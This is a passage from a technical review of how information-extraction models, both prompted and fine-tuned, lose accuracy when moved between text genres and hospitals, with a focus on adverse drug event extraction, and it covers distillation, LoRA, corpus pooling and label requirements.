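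| Prompt for GPT-4 | Politics | Literature | Music | AI | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and examples | 78.6 | 74.4 | 84.2 | 64.8 | 72.5 |
| Examples, no definition | 65.6 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 45.1 | 53.7 |
| Definition, no examples | 62.8 | 53.2 | 63.5 | 42.7 | 41.4 |

Removing the definition from the prompt lowered scores by an average of 20 points, almost as much as removing the examples. A definition addresses concept shift directly because it can state the new corpus's rules, whereas a fine-tuned model has the source corpus's rules in its weights. For side effects, the prompt could tell the model to split lists for PsyTAR and keep them whole for PHEE.

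The full prompt beat the best earlier methods in politics, literature and music, although those methods used 100 to 200 examples from each target domain. Fine-tuned models have since caught up. In *Mitigating Entity Type Confusion in Cross-Domain NER* (2026), Flan-T5 models trained on extra information written by a large language model set new highs in the four domains other than music, where GPT-4's result remained well above those of most smaller models.

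PromptNER's examples always came from the target domain, so its scores measure how well a prompt works after someone has adapted it to that domain, which takes a good definition and a couple of labelled sentences. They don't measure what happens when the examples come from another domain.

Prompting leaves a model's weights fixed, but the model can also bring habits from earlier training that don't come from the demonstrations. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examined whether language models learn to associate a sentence's structure with its subject area during instruction tuning, the general training that makes them follow requests. In one set of tests, applying a familiar structure to a different subject lowered performance at every model size, by an average of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was not an extraction task.

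### When demonstrations from the wrong domain hurt

In BOSS, demonstrations from the wrong genre did no harm. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, found that mismatched demonstrations did do harm. They gave models five demonstrations and asked them to tell two genres apart, such as reviews and news. The test texts were always about one topic, such as sport, and the demonstrations were either about that topic or far from it. Guessing would give 50%.

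| Model | Demonstrations on the topic | Off the topic | Off the topic, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |

The difference between the first two columns is a target drop, because the test texts stay the same. GPT-4o's drop is 21.6 points, nearly as large as the average for fine-tuned models in aspect-based sentiment analysis. The detailed instruction was to use features such as tone, purpose and sentence structure, and to ignore the topic. It recovered a third of GPT-4o's loss and most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

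The prompts probably explain much of the contrast with BOSS. Roussinov and colleagues deliberately left out descriptions of the classes, so the models had to infer the task from the examples alone. If all the reviews in a prompt are about music, a model can easily classify texts by whether they are about music. Extraction prompts normally name their categories, and accuracy should fall less when the prompt also explains what a side effect is. But if the prompt relies on examples to show where mentions begin and end, the model could well apply the source corpus's boundary conventions to the new genre.

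Choosing the demonstrations most similar to the test text doesn't reliably help. When Calderon and colleagues chose source examples this way, scores did not improve. Sometimes all the selected examples had the same label, and the model then gave that label to the test text.

### Model size and leaked test data

Most of these comparisons are between a small fine-tuned model and a much larger prompted one, so the difference in robustness could come from size. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on models of the same size. They gave seven versions of the language model OPT, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the same number of examples, either as training data or in the prompt. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the test set was designed so that relying on shared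 words gives wrong answers.

With 16 examples from a dataset called RTE, fine-tuned models were 12 percentage points more accurate than prompted ones on this test at 6.7 billion parameters, and 11 points more accurate at 13 billion. At 30 billion the two were about level. The pattern was similar with another dataset. Fine-tuning itself does not seem to make a model fragile.

The result doesn't carry over directly to ADE extraction, where models are fine-tuned on thousands of examples rather than 16 and so are far more able to learn patterns specific to one corpus. Still, *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* provides some support from clinical records. It compares the same language models before and after fine-tuning on Spanish psychiatric records. On a test set from a different setting, all of them did better after fine-tuning than with an instruction alone.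 A team that replaces a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a prompted large model changes both model size and method, and the size may account for much of the improvement.

Leaked test data could also make prompted models look more robust than they are. The benchmarks are public, and developers of large models seldom disclose their training data. If a model was trained on the target's labels, its score there will be too high and its measured drop too small. Yuan and colleagues point out that only text published after a model's training data ends is certain to be new to it. In BOSS, text-davinci-003 did better on the news corpus, which dates from 2003, than on Few-NERD, which comes from Wikipedia. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could the number of categories, which is four in the news corpus and eight in Few-NERD.

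There seems to be no published test that prompts a model with ADE examples from notes, articles and posts in turn, and each time has it extract ADEs from all three. Such a test would need only nine combinations of example genre and target genre per model, and no training. Using only text published after the model's training data ends would rule out leakage.

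## Do large language models still lose accuracy across genres once they are fine-tuned?

Fine-tuned large language models still lose accuracy across genres, but usually less than encoders do. In the cleanest test of a change of genre, a fine-tuned encoder lost about 19 F1 points and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters lost about 12. The larger model also beat every prompted model in both genres.

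A study can separate the effects of model size and fine-tuning on cross-genre accuracy only if it compares a fine-tuned encoder with both prompted and fine-tuned versions of a large model. Baroian's test of a fine-tuned GPT-4o doesn't measure cross-genre accuracy, because the training and test posts both came from CADEC.

### From case reports to progress notes

In *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Japanese medical text. The models had to find diseases and symptoms in published case reports and in progress notes, which doctors write to track a patient's condition. Real progress notes are confidential, so ten physicians each wrote notes on the same ten exam-style cases, as they would at work. The annotators used the same guideline for both genres, so the labelling rules did not change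 with the genre.

The table gives strict F1. The prompted models received the guideline and one labelled document from the source genre. The last column is the target drop, averaged over the two directions.

| Model | Reports → reports | Reports → notes | Notes → notes | Notes → reports | Average target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 73.7 | 59.8 | 79.7 | 55.5 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 67.2 | 12 |
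| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 32.6 | 30.5 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 53.4 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 | 3 |

In the two Llama rows, which hold model size constant, fine-tuning raised the average drop from 2 points to 12, so a large model does learn patterns specific to its source genre. But fine-tuning also roughly doubled the score in the new genre, so the larger drop is easy to accept. The two fine-tuned rows show the effect of model size, although Llama also differs from BERT in its pretraining and in how it produces its answers.

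BERT's lead over GPT-4o nearly disappears in one direction, from progress notes to case reports. On case reports, BERT leads by 20 points when both models are given examples from case reports, but by only 1 point when the examples come from progress notes.

Shimizu and colleagues report source drops, by which BERT loses far more going from notes to reports (24.2) than the other way (13.9). Most of that difference arises because BERT finds the notes easier once it has trained on them. Its target drops are 18.2 and 19.9. (Their table also lists a drop of 11.0 for the prompted Llama from notes to reports, but the scores of 37.0 and 35.9 are only 1.1 points apart.)

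The exact size of these drops is uncertain, partly because the within-genre scores come from a fifth of each corpus and the cross-genre scores from all of it. GPT-4o without demonstrations scored 42.0 on that fifth of the notes and 47.7 on all of them, so the choice of test texts alone can shift a score by several points. Overlap between the notes could have the opposite effect and raise the within-genre score. All ten physicians described the same cases, so a model trained on some of the notes had probably already seen the diseases in the rest. Both problems affect BERT and Llama alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the size of either drop.

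### Fewer false extractions

Llama's advantage on the progress notes comes entirely from precision. After training on case reports, the two models found about the same share of the diseases, but BERT returned many more things that were not diseases.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 | 68.9 |

BERT labelled "tumor markers" and "platelets" as diseases, for example. It also returned fragments, such as the single character for "excessive" where the annotators had marked "excessive drainage volume".

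Shimizu and colleagues suggest two reasons why Llama does better. The first is that it writes out the whole sentence with tags around each disease, whereas BERT classifies one token at a time. This can't be the full explanation, because BART also generates its answers, and in MultiADE it lost about as much accuracy as RoBERTa on adverse drug events (ADEs). The second reason, that Llama saw more varied language in pretraining, fits the results better. Llama's scores varied little from one physician to another, while BERT did very badly on some physicians' notes. Both models' scores varied more between clinical cases than between physicians, and Llama's also fell sharply on some cases. Pretraining therefore seems to help more with an unfamiliar style than with unfamiliar diseases.

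For ADEs, better precision would probably help most when a model fine-tuned on patients' posts is applied to clinical notes. It would do little for a model fine-tuned on journal sentences and applied to posts, because the main problem there is missed side effects.

### A new hospital

A change of hospital is a smaller shift than a change of genre, because the texts are still clinical notes. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several Llama models and an encoder, BioClinicalBERT, to find medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments. The 1,413 training notes came from UT Physicians (a medical practice in Texas), MTSamples (a public collection of sample reports) and MIMIC-III (an intensive-care database). The test also included 50 notes from a fourth collection, i2b2, which the models had not trained on.

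They then repeated the training with only 25 notes, all from MIMIC-III. The table gives strict F1 for both versions.

| Test notes | BERT, all training notes | Llama, all training notes | BERT, 25 notes | Llama, 25 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 92.1 | 93.2 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| MTSamples | 83.3 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| MIMIC-III | 81.0 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| i2b2 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 79.3 |

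With all the training notes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat BERT by 7.4 points on i2b2, compared with 1.1 points on UT Physicians. With 25 notes from a single source, its lead on i2b2 was only 1 point. The extra notes from other sources raised BERT's i2b2 score by 1.5 points and Llama's by 7.9. A large model therefore seems to get more out of varied training data, and part of what looks like robustness depends on having such data. (The text says that the 25-note model was also the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but its rows carry the label of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Against the smaller model's full-data score, the gain would be 5.3 points.)

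Despite its size, the Llama model trained on 25 notes lost considerable accuracy on UT Physicians. It scored 17 points below the Llama trained on notes from that source, while BERT's gap was 26 points. On MTSamples, Llama had the larger gap, at 7 points compared with 3 for BERT.

Llama's lead over BERT on i2b2 falls from 7.4 points under strict matching to 3.6 under relaxed matching, so about half of it comes from more accurate boundaries. However, Hu and colleagues report in their error analysis that BERT makes fewer boundary errors, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

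They also tested how well the models link details to each finding, such as a dose to its drug, with BiomedBERT as the encoder. Llama scored higher on i2b2, by 74.4 to 70.3, but it lost more accuracy. Its score was 12 points below its average on the three familiar collections, while BiomedBERT's was 9 points below. A larger model can therefore be the better choice in a new hospital even if it loses more accuracy there.

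Even the hospital does not always change, since some of the i2b2 notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of MIMIC-III.

### Leaving peer reviews out of training

A model trained on several kinds of text can lose surprisingly little accuracy on an unfamiliar genre. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) gave models two texts about the same event or paper and had them extract every pair of sentences that agree, every pair that conflict, and every sentence whose information appears in only one text. The texts were factual news, political news and peer reviews of scientific papers.

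One study fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on factual news, political news and peer reviews, then repeated the training with one domain left out each time. Leaving out either kind of news lowered F1 on that kind by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. The two kinds of news differ more in topic than in genre, and some of the political articles come from the same dataset as the factual ones. Peer reviews are a different genre from news, and leaving them out lowered F1 on them by 4.79 to 6.67 points.

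| Extracted from peer reviews | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on news only | Fine-tuned on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pairs | 39.3 | 53.0 | 59.6 |
| Conflicting pairs | 18.9 | 46.3 | 51.1 |
| Only in the first text | 57.1 | 70.2 | 75.5 |
| Only in the second text | 53.7 | 70.2 | 75.6 |

Training on news alone produced 67% to 85% of the improvement from training on all three domains, so most of what the model learned was evidently about the task rather than about news.

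Some of the remaining loss may come from having less training data, since peer reviews make up 45% of the benchmark. But cutting the training data to a quarter while keeping all three domains lowered F1 by only 2 to 3 points on agreeing and conflicting pairs, so the change of genre is probably the larger cause.

This task avoids two of the worst problems in ADE extraction. Language models labelled all three domains with the same instructions, so the annotation rules don't change with the genre. The answers are also whole sentences, and the scoring accepts approximate matches, so exact boundaries matter little. The small losses therefore indicate what fine-tuned large models can do under favourable conditions, but they don't predict how much accuracy the models would lose when extracting side effects.

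### Unfamiliar categories and annotation rules

Losses are much larger when the categories change too. Multi-task instruction tuning is meant to prepare a model for this. It trains the model on many tasks at once, each phrased as a request, such as "Extract all medical problems from the following clinical note". In *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*, Peng, Dong and colleagues (2025) used four clinical datasets that cover drugs and their side effects, radiology findings and, in two cases, patients' social circumstances. They trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four. This tests shifts in note type and labelling scheme, but only within clinical text.

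The table shows average F1 for GatorTronLlama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further pretraining on clinical text. The model was trained further on these examples, rather than given them as demonstrations in a prompt. The last row is for a model trained only on the dataset in question.

| Labelled examples from the new dataset | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
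| 10 | 75.7 | 71.2 |
| 20 | 78.1 | 76.9 |
| Full training set | 90.1 | 89.8 |

The multi-task model scored 54 points below the fully trained model on entities when it had seen no examples from the new dataset. This gap is about the same as the average ADE loss between genres in MultiADE, even though the multi-task model is far larger than RoBERTa and had trained on three other extraction datasets.

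The multi-task training still helped. Without it, the same model scored 1.6 on entities and 1.9 on relations when it had no examples. Much of that 34-point gain on entities may come from learning the answer format, because five examples were enough to bring the model without multi-task training above 60, and five examples can hardly teach a medical specialty. Once both versions had 5 to 20 examples, the multi-task version led by about 10 to 13 points on entities and 6 to 9 on relations. The averages could also hide large differences between datasets, since training on one of the two datasets on social circumstances can prepare a model for the other, while no other dataset closely resembles the radiology reports.

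Fine-tuning can also make a model do worse on a new corpus if its annotation rules differ from those of the training data. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) describes Qwen3 models trained to write the questions that guide the extraction of event details. On three datasets outside the training data, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model had higher precision than the original, but its recall was 13 to 21 points lower. F1 rose from 49.2 to 56.7 on DocEE, which has long and detailed documents, and fell from 58.3 to 52.9 on GENEVA. The fine-tuned model had learned to return fewer answers, which helped on DocEE but made it miss many answers on GENEVA, where annotators mark several mentions of the same participant.

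### Does it help to train fewer weights?

In the Japanese study and the study by Hu and colleagues, the large models trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), while the encoders trained in the usual way. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is a weight matrix, the model uses

W + BA

where only B and A change during training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

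Some of the large models' robustness could therefore come from LoRA and not from their size. The theory of feature distortion suggests this, because a method that changes the model less should do less damage to what it learned in pretraining. On text like the training data, LoRA scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, on one news corpus and one biomedical corpus.

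The best evidence on accuracy when test text differs from training text comes from a study of P-tuning. This method freezes the model and trains only a "soft prompt", a set of vectors added to the model's input. *Improving Generalizability of Extracting Social Determinants of Health Using Large Language Models* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used P-tuning to extract facts such as employment and housing from clinical notes. In one test, the training notes came from MIMIC-III and the test notes from the University of Washington. In the other, both sets came from one Florida health system, but the training notes were for cancer patients and the test notes were for patients with opioid use. The study tested GatorTron, a clinical encoder, and GatorTronGPT, a clinical model that generates text.

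| Model and method | New hospital, entities | New hospital, entities and relations | New patient group, entities | New patient group, entities and relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, 345 million, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 55.3 | 82.0 | 69.9 |
| GatorTron, 345 million, P-tuned | 73.8 | 61.5 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| GatorTron, 3.9 billion, P-tuned | 83.0 | 72.7 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| GatorTronGPT, 20 billion, P-tuned | 83.8 | 77.0 | 87.5 | 84.4 |

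The P-tuned GatorTronGPT models lost 3.1 points on entities at the new hospital, while fine-tuned encoders in the same group's earlier work lost about 10. But the first two rows of the table suggest that freezing the weights was not the main reason for the smaller loss, since P-tuning lowered the entity scores by about a point at the same model size. The large improvement came with the increase to 3.9 billion parameters, and a version with 8.9 billion did no better.

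P-tuning raises the small model's scores by 6 to 10 points when the model must find relations as well as entities. However, the two models also handle relations differently. The P-tuned model searches the text for the details that belong to each entity, while the fine-tuned model classifies pairs of entities it has already found, so its mistakes in finding entities carry over to the relations.

The table doesn't include a large model with all its weights trained. An earlier comparison by the same group, *Model Tuning or Prompt Tuning?* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), did. Small frozen models did much worse than trainable ones, but frozen models with billions of parameters did about as well as the trainable ones. At the new hospital, the frozen 8.9-billion-parameter GatorTron scored highest. So light training probably reduces the accuracy loss somewhat, but only in large models. This evidence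 comes from a change of hospital, and there still seems to be no comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning across genres.

### What size can and can't do for side effects

The Japanese study allows a rough estimate of how well a larger model might do on ADEs. Llama's average target drop in that study was about 61% of BERT's. If the same ratio held in MultiADE, the average loss between genres would shrink from 53 points to about 33, and the average score in a new genre would rise from 13 to about 34. That would be a big improvement, but the score would still be too low for most uses. The ratio may be too optimistic, because doctors wrote both of the Japanese genres, and patients describe side effects in much more varied language.

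Large models also still misjudge whether a complaint is a side effect. *Relationship Extraction for Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Notes* (2026) compares GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, along with fine-tuned versions, on hospital discharge summaries and outpatient notes. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 52.4, compared with 38.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Its errors included treating existing allergies as new reactions and confusing the reason a drug was prescribed with its side effects. These scores reflect the difficulty of both types of note, but they don't measure how much accuracy a model trained on one type loses on the other.

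A larger model has been trained on far more varied writing by patients and doctors, so it should recognise more unfamiliar wording and make fewer baseless predictions. But pretraining can't teach it the annotation rules of a corpus it wasn't trained on.

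## What restores accuracy in a new genre, and at what cost?

Labelled examples from the new genre restore most of the lost accuracy, and a few hundred documents are often enough to recover much of it. Unlabelled text helps much less by itself, but it helps more once a large language model has labelled it. Labels from other genres add almost nothing when there is already a full training set for the new genre, and mixing them in can lower accuracy.

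### More pretraining on unlabelled text

RoBERTa and similar encoders learned their vectors by predicting hidden words in a large body of text. Continued pretraining repeats this training on unlabelled text from the target genre, such as a forum's archive, before fine-tuning. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan et al., 2020) popularised the method and tested it on text classification.

Training an encoder on thousands of unlabeled drug reviews may bring its representation of "can't keep anything down" closer to that of "vomiting", which could help with unfamiliar wording. But the labels for fine-tuning still come from the source genre, so the model still learns that genre's rate of mentions and annotation rules.

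Pretraining on domain text has produced modest gains in tests on extraction. *Cross-domain Named Entity Recognition via Graph Matching* (2024) reports that pretraining on a large amount of such text raised F1 by an average of 3.48% when added to a method that already used labelled target examples. Building a new vocabulary from the target text seems to matter even less. In *Learning structures of the French clinical language* (2022), a vocabulary made from hospital reports reduced the number of tokens in a typical report by 15% but hardly changed entity recognition on hospital text.

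*Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* (2020) compares the effects of unlabelled text and labels from the same hospitals on MedCAT, a tool that finds medical concepts and links them to a terminology. MedCAT's F1 fell by 4.4 points when it moved from King's College Hospital to another London hospital group. Further training on the new group's unlabelled records raised F1 only minimally on average, while training on 499 annotations restored it to about its original level. At a mental health trust, whose records differ much more, F1 initially fell by 6.2 points, and both kinds of training helped.

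### Labels written by a large model

In distillation, a large language model (the teacher) labels raw text, and a small model (the student) trains on those labels. If the text comes from the target genre, the training data has that genre's wording and roughly the right rate of mentions. The annotation rules come from the teacher, so they match the team's rules only as well as the prompt explains them.

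Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Large Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Extraction*, tried this on ADEs in medical abstracts. They collected about 50,000 abstracts, kept the sentences that name a drug, and had GPT-3.5 list the side effects in each. They then trained PubMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on medical literature, on 40,000 of the sentences in which GPT-3.5 found a side effect. In the scores below, a side effect counts as correct even if its boundaries are only partly right, as long as it is linked to the right drug.

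| Method | Human-labelled sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted (the teacher) | 5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 | 86.5 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on GPT-3.5's labels | 5 | 92.0 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on human labels | 3,417 | 93.4 |

The student scored almost 7 points higher than its teacher. One possible reason is that the teacher's random errors partly cancel out over 40,000 sentences. The student also had an easier task, because Gu and colleagues marked the drug names for it but did not mark them in their published GPT prompt.

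This training method would need to change for clinical notes. Gu and colleagues discarded the sentences in which GPT-3.5 found no side effect, which did little harm because every test sentence mentions one. Very few sentences in clinical notes mention one, so a student model trained this way would never learn to return an empty result.

In *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025) distilled models from OpenAI and Google into BioBERT. They used discharge summaries for drugs, journal abstracts for diseases and cancer progress notes for symptoms. The table gives F1 per token.

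| Mentions | Student, human labels | Student, teacher's labels | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 91 | 87 | 84 |
| Diseases | 89 | 84 | 82 |
| Symptoms | Not tested | 68 | 73 |

On symptoms, the closest of these categories to side effects, the student did worse than its teacher, mainly because it missed more of them (its recall was 59, against the teacher's 69). On ten notes from Stanford, a hospital outside the training data, the students scored 88 on drugs, 73 on diseases and 70 on symptoms. These scores are encouraging, but ten notes are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

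The student model's main attraction is its low running cost, which Vedula and colleagues put at $0.000187 per note, compared with $0.0159 for GPT-4o. Processing a million notes would therefore cost $187 with the student and $15,900 with GPT-4o. At GPT-4o's price, labelling the 2,096 documents in the study's training set would have cost about $33.

Newer teachers have not removed the advantage of human labels, though the difference can be small. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, trained students to recognise ruled-out findings in radiology reports, using 28 training-set sizes from 42 to 4,200 reports. Students trained on human labels scored about 4.2 F1 points higher than those trained on teachers' labels when training sets were small, and 2.2 points higher when they were large. The choice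 among three teachers made little difference. The most accurate, GPT-5.3 Chat, cost about $0.018 per report. Even including the time spent writing the prompt, it was cheaper than any annotator paid more than $1.50 an hour. This task is easier than finding side effects, since two annotators agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.957).

A small human-labelled sample can be more useful as prompt examples for the teacher, the model that labels the training data, than as training data itself. For each of CrossNER's five topics, Zhang, Lan and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 with 100 human-labelled sentences and had it label 2,000 more (*Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, 2026). A BERT model trained on the new labels scored over 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which averaged 79.4 with the same 100 sentences. In the best version, DeepSeek-V3 rechecked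 the lowest-confidence half of its labels, looking separately for invented mentions, missed mentions and wrong categories.

Zhang and colleagues also found that long prompts close much of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. With up to 500 demonstrations, nearly all the large models they tested on four datasets, which included social media posts, matched or beat a BERT model trained on the full training set. In earlier comparisons, most of the prompted models that trailed fine-tuned ones by 10 to 36 points had ten demonstrations or fewer.

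Labelling can be made cheaper by having a smaller model do most of it. For *GLiNER-BioMed* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model labelled 10,000 passages, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on those then labelled another 105,000. *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) found that combining human labels with a language model's labels worked better than using human labels alone, especially for rare categories.

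None of these studies distilled a model for one genre and compared it with a model trained on another, so they don't measure how much of the lost accuracy distillation restores in a new genre. But a student model trained on text from the target genre doesn't have to work across genres.

### Training on one corpus and then another

A team with labels in both genres could train a model on the source genre and then on the target. Dai and colleagues tested this on all pairs of corpora in MultiADE, and also trained one model on all six corpora at once. Their scores cover every category in a corpus, not only ADEs, which is why scores on n2c2 are so much higher here than they were on ADEs alone.

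| Training data | n2c2 | MADE | PHEE | PsyTAR | CADEC | CADECv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 88.1 | 85.2 | 67.5 | 62.1 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Best other corpus, then target | 88.4 | 85.6 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| All six pooled | 84.5 | 82.6 | 66.6 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 70.6 | 70.7 |

Training on another corpus first adds at most 1.8 points. PsyTAR and CADEC both gain this much, and the best source for each is another corpus of posts. These gains are slightly overstated because the middle row shows the best of five sources, chosen by test score. Starting from n2c2's clinical notes changes the score by −0.6 on CADEC, −0.5 on CADECv2 and +1.3 on PsyTAR, so a model trained on notes gives almost no benefit to a team with a full set of labelled posts.

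It could be more useful to a team with only a few labelled posts, a case that Dai and colleagues did not test. *Neural Adaptation Layers for Cross-domain Named Entity Recognition* (2018) varied the amount of labelled Twitter text given to models first trained on news. With the standard transfer methods, the news data tended to help less as the amount of Twitter data grew.

### Why pooling can lower accuracy

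Pooling gave every model more data and still lowered the score on five of the six corpora. PsyTAR lost 13.9 points, over 60% of the total loss. Conflicting labels are a likely reason. If a model can't tell which corpus a sentence x comes from, the labels it learns are a weighted average of the corpora's rules:

P(y | x) = Σ P(k | x) · P_k(y | x)

where the sum runs over the corpora k, P(k | x) is the chance that the sentence comes from corpus k, and P_k(y | x) is how that corpus's annotators would label it.

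Sentences from discharge summaries are easy to tell from forum posts, so learning the labeling rules for posts should do little harm to accuracy on the summaries. But PsyTAR's posts are harder to tell from those in the two CADEC corpora, because they come from the same website. Suppose a patient writes that she took a drug for anxiety. PsyTAR would label the anxiety as the reason for taking the drug, whereas the CADEC corpora would label it as a disease or a symptom. The CADEC corpora supply about 90% of the forum sentences, so the pooled model will usually output their label, which counts as one false output and one miss on PsyTAR.

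PsyTAR has three categories that the CADEC corpora don't use, and they contain 37% of its mentions. If the pooled model gave all of these mentions the wrong category and did everything else as well as before, F1 would fall by up to 37%, from 62 to about 39. The actual score of 48.2 is within that range. CADEC, the only corpus that gained from pooling, shares its categories and most of its guideline with the much larger CADECv2. Pooled scores by category would test this explanation, but Dai and colleagues did not publish them.

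Pooling datasets can also help a lot, but it is hard to predict when. Zhan and Zhang (2024, *Towards Better Multi-task Learning*) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on various mixtures of 12 biomedical datasets. On BioRED, which covers relations between entities such as genes and drugs, the best mixture raised F1 from 53.5 to 64.1. On a dataset of drug interactions, the best mixture raised F1 from 71.1 to 73.9, and the worst lowered it to 41.6. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so each added dataset left less training for the others.

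A simple remedy for conflicting labels is to tag each input with its corpus. Liang, Adjali and Sonntag (2026), in *A Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Generative Framework with Explicit Task and Domain Conditioning*, trained one T5 model on six datasets of events such as cyberattacks, protests and gene expression. They put a short tag in front of each input, for example "Domain: Geneva", followed by the task. In the formula, the tag sets P(k | x) to 1 for the right corpus, so the model no longer has to average conflicting rules.

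The table gives F1 for finding each event's participants and their roles after the model has found the events.

| Dataset | Trained on this dataset only | Trained on all six, with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Genia2013 (biomedical) | 31.5 | 66.0 |
| M2E2 (news) | 40.4 | 44.4 |
| CASIE (cybersecurity) | 52.9 | 55.3 |
| WikiEvents (current events) | 31.3 | 32.4 |
| RAMS (news) | 34.9 | 34.4 |
| Geneva (general) | 63.7 | 61.6 |

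Without Genia2013, the average gain is only 1 point. The gain on Genia2013 is probably due largely to a weak starting point, because an earlier system trained on that dataset alone scored 60.8. Still, pooling did not cause a collapse like the one on PsyTAR. The tags may not be the reason, since Liang and colleagues do not report a model trained on the same mixture without them.

A tag also can't replace labelled examples from the target genre. The model learns what "Domain: Geneva" means from labelled Geneva examples, so a tag for a genre it has never seen would give it no information.

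### A new institution, with and without its labels

*The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) describes a shared task that measured how much target labels help. Fifteen teams extracted facts about patients' drinking, smoking, drug use, work and housing from the social history sections of clinical notes. The notes came from MIMIC-III and the University of Washington (UW) and shared one annotation scheme.

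| Training notes | Test notes | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,504 from MIMIC-III | 373 from MIMIC-III | 90.1 |
| 1,504 from MIMIC-III | 2,010 from UW | 77.4 |
| 1,504 from MIMIC-III and 2,010 from UW | 518 from UW | 88.9 |

The apparent 11.5-point gain from the UW labels is probably an overestimate, because the two sets of UW test notes are not equally hard. The organisers picked most of the 2,010 notes because they were varied and difficult to classify, whereas the 518 notes were a random sample. On 259 randomly chosen UW notes, the top systems without UW labels scored only 4 points below their MIMIC-III level at detecting a fact, and 7 points below at extracting its details. The true gain is therefore probably closer to 4 to 7 points, which is nearly all of the loss.

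A few examples could correct errors like those in the middle row. UW notes contain empty forms ("Tobacco use: _ Alcohol: _"), which the systems treated as facts. The systems also missed "undomiciled" and the names of local shelters, because MIMIC-III notes mostly use "homeless". Teams had two days between receiving the labelled UW notes and submitting their results, so retraining took little time once the labels existed.

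### How many target labels are enough?

No one seems to have published a learning curve for moving an ADE model from one genre to another. The closest evidence comes from smaller shifts and from corpora of different sizes.

When only the hospital changes, a few hundred labels or fewer can restore accuracy, as the 499 used for MedCAT did. *Med7* (2020) describes a model that learned to extract drug details such as dose and frequency from American notes. On records from Oxford, it missed British abbreviations like "BD" (twice daily) and "nocte" (at night). After further training on a small number of Oxford examples, it scored 94.4, about as high as on the American notes.

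Larger shifts require more labeled examples. In the clinical study of multi-task tuning, a model given 20 examples from a new dataset still scored 12 points lower than one trained on the full set. *Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift via Metric Learning for Life Sciences* (2024) also found a large gap between a model trained on about 10% of a target corpus and one trained on all of it. For classifying whole clinical documents, which is easier to label, *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) recommends planning for at least 600 annotations and finds little need for more.

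The corpus sizes in MultiADE give a rough upper limit on how many labelled posts a model needs to extract side effects. Most of the accuracy comes from the first several hundred. A model trained on part of PsyTAR's 891 reviews scores within 4 points of one trained on CADECv2, which has four times as many posts, when each is tested on its own corpus. On CADEC's test set, a more direct comparison, CADECv2's extra labels add less than 2 points.

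Labeling posts also takes less time per ADE, because the posts in CADECv2 contain about 60 times as many ADEs as the same amount of clinical text from n2c2. A team moving from posts to clinical notes would have to read far more text to find each ADE. Published figures for annotation time are scarce, but *Terminologies augmented recurrent neural network model for clinical named entity recognition* (2019) reports that 28 hours of work produced a French hospital corpus good enough for a relaxed F1 of 84 on five categories.

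### A worked choice, from clinical notes to forum posts

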